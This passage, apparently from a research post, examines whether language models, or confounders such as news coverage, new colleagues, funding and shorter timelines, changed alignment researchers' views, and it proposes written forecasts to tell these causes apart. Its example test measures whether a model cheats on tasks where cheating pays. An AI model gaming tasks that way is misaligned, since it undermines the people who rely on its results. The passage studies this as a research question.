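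The timing of the AI experts' shift has a similar weakness as evidence that language models caused it. GPT-3 had been available for two years by the 2022 survey without causing such a shift. ChatGPT may have convinced people because it was better, or because they could finally try such a model themselves. But during the same months, news coverage was constant and famous researchers issued public warnings. Comparing surveys from before and after can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the models. Most respondents were also not alignment researchers, and the median answer about extinction did not change.

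Alignment researchers' beliefs seem to have changed in stages. Many moved away from the classic threat model before GPT-3, so language models can't have started that change, though they may have reinforced it. Timelines shortened in several steps, and language models probably caused much of the shortening after 2022. Greater optimism about alignment difficulty appears mainly in essays written since 2024 by people who had used the models heavily. Language models are a plausible main cause of this optimism, but the only evidence is a handful of people's own explanations of why their views changed.

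### Colleagues, jobs and shorter timelines

Language models arrived after 2020 together with other things that could have changed researchers' views, including new colleagues. The participant who disagreed with Garfinkel thought that most people with considered opinions in 2017 still held roughly the same ones in 2020, but that younger people with machine learning backgrounds had joined and tended to agree with Christiano. Shah objected that he, Christiano and Adam Gleave, another researcher, had not started out in machine learning, but had moved to it because they already disagreed with MIRI's approach. The participant accepted this and corrected their comment.

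Newcomers could still have shifted the average view in later years. Simon Lermen writes in *Simon Lermen's Shortform* that he believes today's safety researchers read Christiano and Yudkowsky less than their predecessors did. Researchers who never absorbed the old arguments could hold different views without having changed their minds. A comment on Adamczewski's essay also suggested that the field had come to include people it once left out. Some people already thought in 2010 that the main danger was bad people using AI, but few would have counted them as part of the field.

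New jobs and funding also make it hard to tell whether language models changed researchers' views. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center started in 2021, and Redwood Research expanded that year, soon after GPT-3. A researcher who joined one of them got a salary, new colleagues and daily experience with language models at the same time. If she then became more optimistic, she might sincerely credit the models when her colleagues had mattered more. Funding can also be a good reason to change a view. MIRI's staff treated rising investment in AI as evidence that AGI would come sooner, which would have been reasonable whatever kind of model the investors were paying for.

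Shorter timelines can change a threat model without any new evidence about alignment. MIRI explained this in 2017: if AGI arrives soon, it is more likely to resemble the machine learning systems that already exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI will resemble present systems if it comes within 15 years, and a 30% chance if it comes later. When she gives the early date a 20% chance, the overall probability that AGI resembles present systems is

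0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%.

If she raises the early date to 60%, it becomes

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%.

She will now spend more time on dangers specific to such systems. She may call this a new view of the problem, although she has learned only that AGI is closer.

Many of these causes are partly effects of language models. Without GPT-3 there might have been fewer jobs, fewer newcomers and longer timelines. Language models may therefore have changed the field a great deal even if few researchers changed their views on alignment because of how the models behaved. This matters when changes of view are used as evidence that alignment is easier, because a researcher who became less worried after a language-model company hired her may have been influenced by her colleagues rather than by the models' good behavior.

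### Evidence that could separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be a forecast that a researcher writes down before a model's release, along with what would change her mind. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that current alignment methods will fail on superhuman systems. She picks a test, such as whether the next model cheats on fewer than 5% of a fixed set of tasks where cheating pays. She writes that she will go down to 50% if the model passes and up to 80% if it fails, and she thinks it has a two-thirds chance of passing. Her numbers are consistent, because

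2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 80% = 60%.

The model passes, and a year later her estimate is 20%. By her earlier standard, the test result accounts for 10 points of the 40-point drop. The other 30 must have another cause, perhaps a new argument, a new employer or a later model.

This method would sometimes underestimate a model's effect on someone's views. Carlsmith had mostly expected rapid progress, and still felt differently once he tried the models. Nobody can list in advance every way a new system might surprise them, so some of the missing 30 points could be a reasonable response to behaviour the test didn't cover. The researcher could reduce this problem by writing a second note in the first week after the release, before reading what others think.

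Alignment researchers have written down forecasts about research results and about other people's opinions, but neither of the following examples recorded what evidence would change a forecaster's own view of alignment. MIRI predicted its own progress in five research areas on a scale from 1 to 5, and later scored the results. For 2015 and 2016, five of the ten predictions were exactly right. In *Competition*, a forum contest built around one of Shah's forecasts, entrants predicted when more than half of AGI researchers would agree with certain safety concerns. The rules stated in advance what would happen if the share never passed one half, and which objections to the hypothetical survey to ignore.

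Differences in access to models could also help show what changed researchers' views. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for months before its public release in March 2023. If using the model changed people's views, safety researchers there should have changed theirs during those months, before similar researchers elsewhere. If news coverage and public debate were the cause, both groups should have changed their views at about the same time, after the release. Dated messages or internal forecasts might still show which happened, though only OpenAI and its former staff could check them.

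A survey could compare changes in beliefs that language models bear on directly with changes in beliefs that they have little bearing on. For example, a model that reliably understands what people mean is evidence about how hard it is to specify human values, but much weaker evidence about whether two countries will fight a war over AI. If a researcher becomes more hopeful about both by the same amount, the cause is more likely to be her general mood, employer or friends than the model. The survey would also need to cover periods without a major release, because researchers like Shlegeris were changing their minds every year anyway.
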